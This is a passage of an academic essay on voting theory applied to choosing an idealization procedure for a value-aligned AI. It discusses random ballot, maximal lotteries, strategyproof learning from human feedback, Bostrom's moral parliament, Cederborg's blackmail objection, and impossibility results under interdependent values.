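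So it matters whether people choosing an idealization procedure are likely to have a clear favourite. They may have one even if they barely understand the procedures, because vague forecasts bring all the expected utilities closer together, and b depends only on the relative size of the gaps. For b to be high, a voter must be less sure which of her top two is better than she is that both beat the third.

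Some of the nine voters are probably in this position. Light correction is fairly familiar, while full information and long group deliberation would both change people's values in ways nobody has seen. Suppose an A-first voter thinks that A has a 60% chance of turning out well, B 55% and C 10%. If she cares only about whether the result is good, her b is (55 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.9. A C-first voter who distrusts any large extrapolation might give C a 60% chance, B 15% and A 10%, which makes her b 0.1. OMNI\* would protect her but not the A-first voter. With longer lists, more voters have a high b, because someone who wants people to deliberate for a thousand years will probably be almost as happy with nine hundred.

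Building on work by Arunava Sen, Lederer notes that Gibbard's conclusion returns if a rule must give two kinds of voter no incentive to lie: those who care about almost nothing except their favourite, and those who are almost indifferent between their top two and care much less for the rest. Random dictatorship is then the only ex post efficient rule. This assumes that both kinds can occur with any ranking, so a voter could be torn between A and C. Designers might escape the result if they were confident that people would see only A and B as close substitutes, but they would then be relying on knowledge of how people view the procedures.

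### Voters who don't know how others will vote

The C-first voter who gained by lying under plurality voting knew that A was one vote ahead of B. In a large group, she would have to guess. In *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences*, McLennan (2007) asks whether such uncertainty makes better rules possible. He requires honest voting to be the best strategy only for a voter who sees the other ballots as independent draws from a single distribution of rankings. Even if she thinks it likely that exactly four others put A first and three put B first, she must allow for other splits, and a lie that helps in one may hurt in another.

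McLennan proves that with three or more options, any rule that satisfies this weaker condition, treats all voters alike and is ex post efficient must be random ballot, the random dictatorship that gives every voter an equal chance of being the dictator. Some other rules become possible if voters needn't be treated alike, but averaging their results over every way of assigning the same ballots to the voters gives random ballot again. He also extends the theorem to elections in which nobody knows how many people will vote.

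The main step is to show that the rule is still localized, as in Gibbard's proof. Suppose two ballots have the same set of options at their head, but switching from one to the other changes the set's total probability for some combinations of the other ballots. We can describe each combination by the number of voters with each ranking, which makes it a point in space. McLennan picks a corner of the region that these points span. There is always a distribution of rankings that makes the corner combination far more likely than all the others in which the switch matters. A voter with this belief can ignore the others, and if she cares mostly about getting something from the set, she will want to use whichever of the two ballots makes that more likely. (The 2007 draft considers only combinations in which the switch raises the set's probability. The argument also needs those in which it lowers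 the probability, and works once they are included.)

The proof relies on allowing voters to hold very lopsided beliefs. McLennan accepts this and says that critics should explain why certain beliefs don't need to be considered. There is a good case for excluding some of them if voters know very little. Suppose a voter thinks that every ranking is equally likely for each of the others. If a rule treats all procedures alike, she will think a procedure's chance of winning depends only on where she ranks it. As long as higher places bring higher chances, she does best by ranking the procedures honestly. Even plurality voting then gives her no reason to vote dishonestly. But a single opinion poll could change her beliefs enough to give her one, and a vote on what an AI will do with everyone's values would attract many polls.

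### Maximal lotteries

Another approach changes how voters compare lotteries. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, assume that a voter prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to give her the better result when each is drawn once. The size of the difference doesn't matter. One can think of her as minimizing the chance of regretting her choice.

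The rule most closely associated with this idea uses maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984. A lottery is maximal if, when we draw one option from it and another from any rival lottery, at least as many voters on average prefer the first option as prefer the second. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls such lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners". If there is an ordinary Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it, so B wins among the nine voters.

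The rule uses chance when there is a cycle. Suppose the nine voters' ballots are:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B beats A by one vote, C beats B by one vote, and A beats C by five. The maximal lottery gives B a probability of 5/7 and A and C 1/7 each. We can check this by comparing the lottery with choosing A for certain. B's advantage over A contributes 5/7 × 1 and C's disadvantage contributes 1/7 × 5, so they cancel out. The same happens against B and against C.

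Suppose that one of the three voters who reported A, C, B is lying and really ranks B second. If she had been honest, B would have been the Condorcet winner. Her lie moves a probability of 1/7 from B to A, her favourite, and another 1/7 from B to C, her last choice. She gains in expected utility if b, her utility for B, is less than ½, but she gains nothing by pairwise comparison, because the lie is as likely to give her a worse result as a better one.

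Maximal lotteries keep this protection whenever either the honest result or the result of the lie is certain, but not when both involve chance. In most profiles without a Condorcet winner, some voter can gain by lying even in the pairwise sense. Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more options, every rule that always adopts a Condorcet winner has this weakness in some profile. For three options, they construct such a rule without the weakness.

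Pairwise comparison is also an odd way to judge lotteries. A voter who uses it is indifferent between her second choice for certain and an even chance of her first or fourth choice. She is also indifferent between that gamble and an even chance of her second or third choice. Yet she prefers her second choice for certain to an even chance of her second or third. And if she thinks C would be a catastrophe and A is only slightly better than B, she ought to care more about the added chance of C than that of A.

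In practice, maximal lotteries may be easier to defend than the theorems suggest. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, found in simulations that the rules were rarely manipulable and often didn't use chance at all, especially with few options. With up to 21 options, the average number that had any chance of winning was below four. Versions that take the size of majorities into account, as in the example, left less to chance than versions that consider only which option wins each majority vote. The versions that count majority size are also the only efficient ones, though they are among the most manipulable. According to Lederer, the journal version of the study found that random ballot tends to leave a good deal to chance. How well these results apply to a vote on idealization procedures depends on how closely the simulated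 preferences match those of real voters.

Maximal lotteries also depend heavily on who votes and which options are available. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses them to compare AI models, shows that a small change in the mix of people can greatly change the lottery's probabilities, even if every majority still prefers the same option. In the example above, if A beat C by one vote instead of five, B's probability would fall from 5/7 to 1/3. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes a case where two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the second has no chance of winning. Adding a third option creates a cycle and raises the rejected option's probability to 1/3. Designers who controlled the list of procedures could therefore give a chance of winning to one that voters had rejected.

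### Approximating an ordinary vote count

A group could instead keep Gibbard's full guarantee and settle for a rule that approximates an ordinary voting method. Many voting methods give each option a score and elect the highest scorer. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, measures how close a strategyproof rule can come to such a method. He compares the expected score of the option the rule selects with the highest score available, in the worst case over all possible ballots.

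| Method | An option's score | Best guaranteed share of the highest score, with m options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Voters who rank it first | On the order of 1/√m |
| Borda | Options ranked below it, added up over all ballots | About 1/2 |
| Copeland | Rivals it beats in majority votes | About 1/2 |
| Maximin | Votes it gets against its toughest rival | No useful guarantee |
| Veto | Voters who don't rank it last | Close to 1 |

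Two simple rules achieve the useful guarantees. The first picks a voter at random and selects each option with probability proportional to the points she gives it. For plurality this is random ballot, and for Borda it is the points scheme described earlier. The second holds a majority vote between two randomly chosen options, which does as well as possible for Copeland when m is large.

Procaccia calculated that random ballot achieves, on average, at least 2/(√m + 1) of the highest plurality score, where m is the number of procedures. This is 73% with three procedures and 18% with a hundred. In the worst case with a hundred, one procedure has 10% of the first places and the other 99 share the rest equally, so random ballot picks the leader only one time in ten.

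The Borda figure is less impressive than it looks, because choosing blindly also guarantees half of the highest score. Procaccia shows that strategyproof rules can hardly do better when the list is long. In his example, every ballot has the same good option at a random place among the top √m, and the other options rotate through the remaining places. A rule that uses a single ballot can't identify the good option among the top ones, and a vote between two fixed options will usually leave it out. By Gibbard's theorem, the same limit applies to every strategyproof rule. Both methods do better with the nine voters, where the points scheme achieves about 87% of the highest Borda score and blind choice 75%.

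The veto result is misleading for a different reason. On a long list, few voters rank any one of most options last, so almost any choice scores well. Procaccia points out that a group would want to minimize the number of voters who rank the chosen option last, and that this is hard to approximate because the best option may be ranked last by no one.

### Almost strategyproof learning from human feedback

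Researchers have also tried a weaker guarantee in AI training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who each compare pairs of an AI's outputs and may lie to influence its behaviour. Like Wojtowicz and colleagues, they assume that each person's reward is linear in an output's features, and they judge the AI by the labellers' average reward.

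Methods that maximize total reward give people a reason to exaggerate, as Cleo did earlier. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can reduce the average reward from almost its maximum to almost zero. She does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, to steer the AI towards outputs that she likes and the others don't.

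Full strategyproofness also limits the reward a method can guarantee. They prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Their proof sketch relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that don't use chance. But random ballot can do this badly too, because it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. With nine labellers, it may achieve a total reward of 1 where the compromise would achieve almost 9.

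Their alternative is almost strategyproof. It works in four steps:

1. The method estimates each labeller's weights from her comparisons.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers, allowing for every set of weights within the margins.
4. It picks the behaviour that does best if the true medians are the least favourable of these.

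The most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain. Her comparisons must also be informative about every way the AI might behave, not only about the best way, because a lie could push the AI towards any of them.

To avoid the 1/k limit, the method must also assume that the AI can adjust each feature independently of the others. A similar restriction made majority voting on separate decisions strategyproof. With accurate estimates, the AI moves each feature in the direction that most labellers want, so in the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Cleo, the method would achieve only a third of the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss disappears as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, but their proof requires the median weights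 to approach the average weights. The medians won't approach the averages in a population where a minority cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. For example, with a thousand copies each of Ann, Bob and Cleo, the method would still achieve only a third of the highest total.

Using the method to choose an idealization procedure would be even harder. People would have to compare examples of what the procedures do, and the examples would have to cover every procedure the AI might adopt. But nobody can yet supply examples of what people would value after ten thousand years of deliberation.

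## Whether a lottery over people would be acceptable

Suppose the nine voters accept all four premises of the argument for a lottery and also want to treat everyone alike. Random ballot is then the only rule left. They can adopt it, or they can give up a premise if they decide its results are bad enough.

### The case for drawing a ballot

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, the legal scholar Akhil Amar (1984) considered electing American legislators by lottery. Each district would draw one ballot at random and seat the candidate named on it, so a candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning. Amar offered this as a thought experiment, but he thought it had advantages over majority rule. Most of them also apply to a vote on idealization procedures.

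Under majority rule, how much a vote matters depends on how others in the district vote. Someone whose party always gets 30% in her district could stay at home without changing the result. If the district draws one ballot at random, she has the same chance as everyone else of deciding the result, however the others vote. Each of the nine voters has a 1/9 chance, whereas under plurality voting an honest C-first voter had no effect on the result.

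A voter's ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then it decides the outcome, so she should name her favourite. She doesn't have to rank the rest, which helps if the list has twenty procedures that few people fully understand.

Amar objects to rules under which 51% of a district wins 100% of the time. Under his proposal, influence grows in proportion to support, so an incumbent with 60% of the vote still has a reason to court the other 40%. Advocates of a procedure would likewise have a reason to keep persuading people, because each convert adds 1/9 to its chance of being chosen, however many supporters it already has. Amar also expects majorities that can't be sure of winning to treat minorities better.

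The draw always selects somebody's favourite procedure, so there is never another that all nine would have preferred. The word "dictatorship" also overstates the drawn voter's power, because her own values get no extra weight.

### What the draw gives up

Gibbard calls random ballot and all the other mixtures grossly defective. He expects readers to share this judgement and doesn't argue for it at length. He had hoped for schemes that use the ballots to find one or more good options and leave only the choice among those to chance. Random ballot instead ignores every ballot except one. A group also can't reduce the role of chance without giving up something else. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) proved that a rule which respects unanimity and limits chance in his sense is either manipulable or dictatorial.

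To see what the nine voters could lose, suppose again that each of them values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.9 and her last at 0.

| Voters | Expected utility of the draw | Utility of B for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 who rank A, B, C | 4/9 + 3/9 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 3 who rank B, A, C | 3/9 + 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 who rank C, B, A | 2/9 + 3/9 × 0.9 = 0.52 | 0.9 |

Everyone would be better off with B than with the draw. The draw produces a total of about 6.2, which is 26% less than the 8.4 B would produce. (Wojtowicz and colleagues measured losses of 16% to 42% in real datasets, though they count from a different zero point.) By Gibbard's Corollary 2, a strategyproof rule can avoid every loss of this kind only if it has a fixed dictator. If that dictator were a voter who ranks A first, the two voters who rank C first would get 0.

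A defender of the draw can reply that this loss depends on how much voters value B. If B is worth b to an A-first voter, the draw is worth 4/9 + 3b/9 to her, so she prefers getting B for certain to the draw only if b is above 2/3. For a C-first voter, the threshold is 1/3. The earlier C-first voter who distrusted any large extrapolation had a b of 0.1. The draw is worth about 0.26 to her, so it protects her from getting B for certain, which is worth only 0.1.

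Because the ballots are the same in both cases, designers who see only rankings can't tell whether B would please everyone or would override two people who strongly object. But this is a better defense of the designers than of the rule. If b is 0.9 for everyone, all nine voters know that they like B, but under the rule they have no honest way to say so.

### Bargaining before the draw

Voters who would all lose by the draw have a reason to agree beforehand to put B first. The deal has to bind them, however. An A-first voter who secretly puts A first gets

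8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 1 = 0.911,

which is slightly more than the 0.9 she gets by keeping her word. A C-first voter gains as much by breaking hers. If all six of them do so, the group is back to the original lottery.

In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggests that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right should decide how to act by imagining this kind of bargaining. She pictures a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues, and vote. They believe that an action's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large bloc has to take small ones seriously. In fact, the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random.

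Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with the example of Kira choosing dinner. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want pork pie, which would please her most. Another 30 care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 will accept anything without pork. Under plurality voting without negotiation, the pie could easily win. If delegates believe chance will decide, those who hate the thought of pork or clams have reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The curry has much the same role here as B has among the nine voters.

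Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from random dictatorship because the winning ballot may be one that a delegate cast for a compromise. They also concede that a real lottery might look much less attractive after an option that almost everyone shunned had won. They adopt Bostrom's remedy, which is to let the delegates expect a lottery but then choose the option with the most votes. This works because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord note that real members of a parliament would realize, at least over time, that there was no lottery. If the nine voters knew that the group would count the ballots instead of drawing one, they would be back to plurality voting, which rewards lying.

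### Cederborg's objection

Yudkowsky drew on Bostrom's parliament to explain how CEV could avoid being a majority vote. Since delegates can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could prevent it without seizing control of the AI. Thomas Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the same mechanism favours people who want to do harm, and he took the argument further in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*.

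Cederborg's example is Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If nobody makes a deal with Bill, his delegate votes for an outcome in which the AI makes everyone suffer. The other delegates believe that this vote might win, so they will offer concessions to change it. The worse the harm Bill wants to inflict, the more he can ask for.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Give the good outcome a value of 1 and an empty future a value of 0. If negotiations fail, everyone else expects

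0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so they would rather let the 1% have the entire future than face the lottery, as long as the 1% leave them unharmed. Yudkowsky calls this more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from random dictatorship. He adds that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

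The calculation gives the worst deal that the majority would accept, and they might do better. Suppose both sides gain equally from an agreement, and the 1% value having the whole future to themselves as highly as their hell, at 1. Without a deal they expect 0.01. If the majority keeps a share s of the future, equal gains require

s + 0.01 = (1 − s) − 0.01,

so s is 0.49 and the 1% still get just over half. If the hell is 200 times as bad, the majority's expectation without a deal falls to −1.01, and the same rule leaves them nothing.

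Yudkowsky describes the model as giving each participant a random chance of becoming dictator. Bostrom's text contains no dictator, and in his version the 1% would never win a vote, but the delegates don't know that. A delegate without a deal votes for its favourite outcome and expects it to win with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so negotiations start from the same place as they would under a random dictatorship. The majority would be giving up the future to prevent a win by the 1% that could never happen.

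In a later comment, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom called the randomization fake and said that delegates should not engage in blackmail, though he had not fully specified what that meant. A ban on blackmail wouldn't stop Bill, because he is only voting for what he wants, not threatening to do something he would otherwise have no wish to do.

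Bostrom designed the parliament for moral theories, where the problem rarely comes up. As Cederborg says, it would be surprising if someone took seriously a moral theory on which another of her theories should suffer. But among billions of people, some are certain to want others to suffer.

Cederborg also considers two fixes, the first of which keeps the assumption of chance but lets delegates vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off. He objects that in a group of billions, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will leave someone worse off, so delegates would have no action to vote for.

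The second repair drops the assumption of chance, which removes the minority's advantage but also a protection. Suppose 51% of people agree on everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always adopts the Condorcet winner must then choose this outcome, however little the 51% care about it. If the 51% believed that the 49% had a real chance of winning, they would immediately trade this preference away in a deal. The Condorcet rule is therefore not enough for people who reject lotteries because of Bill, since they also need a rule that restrains this majority.

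### How far the objection applies to a vote on procedures

A voter in the lottery can choose only from a fixed menu of procedures, whereas delegates in the parliament can ask for anything an AI can do. Even a voter who hates the others can therefore do them no more harm than the worst procedure on the menu would.

This also limits what C's supporters can extract from other voters. Suppose the two C-first voters offer to vote for B in return for a favour. B's probability would rise to 5/9, which would raise the value of the draw to an A-first voter from 0.74 to 0.94, so she would give up at most 0.2 for the deal. But if C were worth −10 to her instead of 0, the draw without the deal would be worth 0.74 − 2.22 = −1.48, and C's supporters could demand much more. So the menu protects people only if its worst item is tolerable.

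A secret ballot would make such deals hard to enforce, because nobody could check whether the C-first voters had kept their promise. But it would make the good agreement, to vote for B, just as hard to enforce. A group that wants that agreement has to allow binding deals, which would let people like Bill bargain too.

Even with a tolerable menu, the problem remains at later stages. The winning procedure only determines what each person would value, and the AI then has to combine the results. If it uses Bostrom's parliament to do that, Bill regains his advantage. The choice of procedure could still matter a lot, because full information or long deliberation might change Bill's mind, while light correction would probably leave his wishes unchanged.

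The fixed menu gives no protection if it includes the option "idealize only me". If a voter who picks this wins the lottery, the AI acts on her values alone, which is dictatorship in the ordinary sense. If 1% of voters wanted Yudkowsky's hell, there would be a 1% chance of getting it. Even people who wish no one harm might choose the option, because it would serve them better than anyone else's first choice.

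Amar foresaw something similar in elections. People might vote for themselves in the hope of winning the perks of office, which would turn the election into a pure lottery. He suggested drawing only from ballots for candidates who receive more than, say, 1% of the vote. That would eliminate "idealize only me" as long as each person's version counts as a separate option, but it would also give some voters a reason to lie. If only five voters in a thousand favour an unusual procedure, their honest ballots never enter the draw. One of them could instead name a popular second choice and add about 1/1,000 to its chance of being drawn. The threshold also would not exclude a malicious procedure with 2% support.

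The designers could instead allow only procedures that treat everyone by the same rule. This excludes "idealize only me", but an impartial rule can still put one person in charge. In Cederborg's example, an AI rescales everyone's utilities to the same variance, adds them up, and picks the outcome with the highest total. One person, Bob, gives the maximum utility to exactly one outcome and the minimum to all the rest.

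If Bob assigns a utility of 1 to one of N possible outcomes and 0 to the rest, his utilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 widens the gap between his one good outcome and the others to about √N. The gap is only 2 for someone who finds half the outcomes good and half bad, so Bob can outvote about √N/2 such people. With 10²² possible outcomes, that is 50 billion people, more than the population of the world, so Bob gets whichever outcome he wants even though the rule rescales everyone's utilities in the same way.

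Under random ballot, a procedure can win with a single supporter, so the designers couldn't rely on voters to weed out bad procedures. They would have to examine how each procedure behaves when some people have strange or hostile values, and put on the ballot only those they could accept as the final result. This is a heavy responsibility for designers who held a vote partly to give up control.

Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He argues that any AI that simply does what a group wants lacks this safeguard, and that this is the common cause of the problems with Bill, Bob and the 51%. The designers could require the safeguard in every procedure on the menu and in the method for combining the results. All the procedures voters could choose from would then limit how much other people's hatred can harm them. But it isn't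 clear which preferences should count as being about a particular person, since an AI that reshapes the whole world affects everyone, even when it has no preferences about them in particular.

### A draw that happens only once

Amar would not have used a lottery for this decision. He relies on the law of averages, which needs many draws. In a legislature with a hundred seats, a party with 5% support in every district would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats. Amar (1995) later wrote in *Lottery Voting* that odd results in single districts would average out across the system. The idealization vote has only one draw, so an odd result can't average out. If a hundred groups like the nine voters each held a draw, C would win in about 22 of them, but one group that holds one draw gets C completely or not at all.

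For this reason, Amar rules out lotteries for choosing a governor. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, a lottery would put about one eccentric in a legislature of fifty, where they couldn't do serious damage, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. A governor would at least leave office eventually. Part of the appeal of Amar's system is that every group gets its turn over the years, but supporters of an idealization procedure that loses the lottery may never get one.

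He also rejects lotteries for deciding individual bills, because the losers could submit the same bill again the next day. The nine voters would have the same problem, since up to seven of them would fail to get their favourite and could hope for better luck in another draw. To prevent repeated draws, the group would have to make the result binding, even if the AI could technically switch to another procedure later.

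A one-off lottery may still be fair. Amar cites an 1842 American case on how to choose whom to sacrifice in an overcrowded lifeboat. The court held that the choice must be made by lot where conditions permit, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. No later draw could compensate the losers, but the argument from equal chances is about people's position before the draw, so it doesn't depend on repetition.

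The people in the lifeboat have no compromise available, but the nine voters have B. If all nine value their second choice at 0.9, a lottery that usually passes over B is hard to justify to any of them. If each cares about little except her first choice, their situation is much closer to the lifeboat, and equal chances may be the fairest option. The lottery is therefore easiest to defend when people disagree most deeply, which is also when the losers have the most to lose.

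The designers could reduce that loss by allowing only procedures that leave some decisions open. A procedure might, for instance, return decisions to individuals after a time, as Yudkowsky thought a collective decision could. People who lost the draw would then keep some say over their own future. But a voter who wants the AI to settle certain questions permanently couldn't vote for her favourite procedure, because the designers would already have excluded it.

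## What changes when people rank procedures by predicted outcomes

The case for a lottery assumes private values, meaning that no voter would change her ranking if she knew what the others know. This is reasonable for pizza toppings but less so for idealization procedures, because a voter ranks those partly by what she wants and partly by where she thinks each one leads, and someone else may have a better guess about that. Whether Gibbard's theorem applies to the nine voters depends largely on whether they would change their rankings after hearing each other's forecasts.

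If people all came to share forecasts, their rankings might have enough structure for the group to use the median rule or the Condorcet rule instead of a lottery.

Suppose instead that voters' forecasts differ and they would learn from one another. Economists call this interdependent values, because other people's information would change how a voter ranks the options. Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover this case, and the results that do are more negative.

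The theorem applies without modification only if voters have different forecasts and each would keep her own whatever the others said. People could then predict anything, so any combination of rankings can occur, and nobody's ranking depends on what anyone else knows. A defender of the lottery therefore has to assume that voters would not revise their forecasts after hearing other people's.

### A drawn voter who lacks information

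Suppose Ann and Bob are the only voters and they use random ballot. Ann wants religious traditions to survive, and Bob wants them to die out. Full information (A) will either preserve the traditions or dissolve them. Group deliberation (B) would weaken them, which is worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob. Ann thinks A has an 80% chance of preserving the traditions, so A is worth 0.8 to her and she ranks it first. Bob has studied how people's beliefs change as they learn more, and he knows that A will dissolve the traditions.

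The group draws Ann's ballot and adopts A. She gets 0 instead of 0.6 and wishes she had put B first.

The designers could try to prevent this by asking Bob what he knows and adopting whatever Ann would choose if she knew it too. But Ann and Bob want opposite things:

| What A would do | Value of A to Ann | Value of B to Ann | Value of A to Bob | Value of B to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the traditions | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
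| Dissolve the traditions | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

If Bob tells the truth, the designers adopt B, which is worth 0.4 to him. If he claims that A would preserve the traditions, they adopt A, which is worth 1 to him. He would also lie if the facts were the other way round. The designers can't solve this by assuming the opposite of whatever he says, because he would then tell the truth and still mislead them. If Bob's report can change the result, he will use it to get the procedure that is worse for Ann.

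Random ballot still gets honest votes, though the voters may be badly informed. Ann had no reason to vote differently given what she knew, because her ballot counts only if the group draws it, and the draw tells her nothing about Bob's evidence. In a majority vote among many people, she would have to consider what an even split implies about the others' evidence, because her vote would matter only if they split evenly. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) cites an example by Ali and colleagues in which majority rule does worse than a benchmark that assumes no information at all, because the voters don't vote truthfully.

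### Why interdependent values leave almost no truthful rules

Under a stricter standard, ex post incentive compatibility, each person does best to report her information honestly, whatever the others know, as long as they are honest too. With private values, this is the same as strategyproofness.

Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, study this standard for groups that can't use payments. In their main example, two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob again, choose between a safe option, worth 0 to both, and a risky one. Each has some evidence about the risky option, in the form of a number between −1 and 1. The option is worth a person's own number plus half of the other person's. Three combinations of evidence are enough to see the problem:

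| Ann's number | Bob's number | Value of the risky option to Ann | Value of the risky option to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.05 |

Only Bob's number changes between the top and middle rows, and he wants the risky option in both. If the rule were more likely to choose that option in one of these rows, he would report that row's number whichever number was really his, so the rule must treat the two rows alike. Only Ann's number changes between the middle and bottom rows, and she wants the safe option in both, so the rule must treat these alike too. The rule must therefore do the same thing when both people want the risky option as when both want the safe one.

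Feng and colleagues extend this argument to all combinations of evidence and conclude that a truthful rule has to ignore the reports altogether. Gibbard's theorem is less restrictive, since it allows a majority vote between two options and a dictatorship. Even a dictatorship fails in this setting, because a dictator who decided on her own evidence would sometimes change her mind after hearing the other person's.

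The general theorem covers any number of people and options, provided that evidence varies continuously and the rule doesn't use chance. It also requires that whenever a person is indifferent between two options, somebody else's evidence can tip her either way, and that person's preferences don't match hers exactly. This influence and the difference in preferences can both be tiny. In the example, the conclusion still holds if we replace the half with any fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

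At 0, values are private. At 1, Ann and Bob agree on everything once they have pooled their evidence, so both want the truth to be known. In the earlier example, Ann, Bob and Cleo ranked the procedures in a cycle although all three had an ideal point of 50. Their case may also be at 1. If they pooled their evidence and came to the same forecasts, they would agree on how to rank the procedures and would not need to vote.

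The jump from possible to impossible makes the practical difference look larger than it is. If the fraction is β, a dictator who uses only her own evidence loses at most β by not knowing the other person's. When β is 0.05, that loss is small. When β is 0.5, she can lose up to 0.5, and if all combinations of evidence are equally likely, she makes the wrong choice one time in eight. Feng and colleagues themselves call the standard "chokingly stringent".

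Allowing payments makes a few more rules truthful. In the example, the group could charge each person half of the other's number whenever it picks the risky option (and pay her if that number is negative). Each person would then care only about her own evidence. But the group would have to know the fraction exactly and measure everyone's stake in money, and the method fails when evidence is more complicated. *The Limits of ex Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) allows payments and lets each person's evidence have several dimensions, such as one number for what a procedure does to religion and another for what it does to family life. It proves that, except in special cases, a truthful rule that doesn't use chance must again be constant, because any other rule would require certain rates at which one piece of evidence makes up for another to be the same for everyone.

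These two theorems assume that evidence varies continuously. In *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno prove without this assumption that only constant mechanisms are ex post incentive compatible in environments they call "knit and strict". Their result is more general but, as Feng and colleagues point out, harder to check in a particular case. It is about mechanisms that select alternatives, so it doesn't settle what a group could do with lotteries.

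A truthful rule may still exist if people's information is coarse. Suppose Ann and Bob each know only whether their own evidence is good (1) or bad (−1), and neither person's evidence is enough to change the other's mind. The group can then get truthful reports by choosing the risky option only when both report good evidence. But evidence about idealization is unlikely to come in just two grades.

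### What chance can and cannot repair

With two options, the impossibility also covers rules that use chance, as the argument from the three rows shows. With three or more it doesn't. Feng and colleagues add a third option, worth −1 to both people, and construct a rule that rewards honesty. If the reported numbers are x and y, the rule picks the risky option with probability (4 + 2x + 2y)/11, the third option with probability (x² + xy + y²)/11, and the safe option otherwise. If Ann's true number is x and she reports t instead, her expected utility falls by

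(t − x)²/11,

so every lie costs her something, whatever Bob's number is.

The third option is worse for both people than the safe one, whatever the evidence. The rule still picks it up to 3/11 of the time, including when both people have the best possible evidence for the risky option. Like the quadratic lottery, the rule keeps people's reports honest by sometimes choosing an option nobody wants.

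If we keep the premise that the group must never use a procedure when everyone prefers another, the rule can't use the third option. That leaves only two options, and the impossibility returns. The same reasoning applies to a longer list if, over some continuous range of evidence, everyone ranks the same two procedures above all the rest and people's preferences are interdependent in the way Feng and colleagues describe. So when voters would learn from each other, the premises of the argument for a lottery can contradict one another, in which case no rule, including random ballot, is both efficient and free of regret.

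One response is to require only that each person's report be best given what the mechanism reveals. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007) consider this weaker standard in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* and give an example in which a group can meet it. Random ballot also appears to meet it if the group publishes only the drawn ballot. If Ann is drawn, she learns nothing about Bob, and if Bob is drawn, her own ballot made no difference. But random ballot meets this standard only because Ann never finds out what Bob could have told her.

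### Voters who keep their own forecasts

Some disagreements would remain even after people shared all their evidence. Nobody has watched people deliberate for ten thousand years, so forecasts of what would happen depend heavily on general assumptions about human nature. If Ann and Bob started from the same assumptions and had only seen different things, each should treat the other's forecast as evidence. But if Bob's assumptions differ from Ann's, learning this might not change her forecast at all.

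For voters like these, private values are a reasonable approximation, and the results favouring random ballot are robust. Leung, Lui and Pass (2015) strengthen McLennan's theorem about voters who see the other ballots as independent draws in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*. They replace his efficiency requirement with a very weak condition that may fail with a small probability ε, and still find that a rule that treats voters alike must be within order ε of random dictatorship.

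Plans that make the decision depend on how the world turns out don't help these voters either. Bahel and Sprumont's *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (2020) implies that no strategyproof rule for choosing such plans both respects unanimity and treats all voters alike, so a group that insists on equal treatment still needs an outside random draw.

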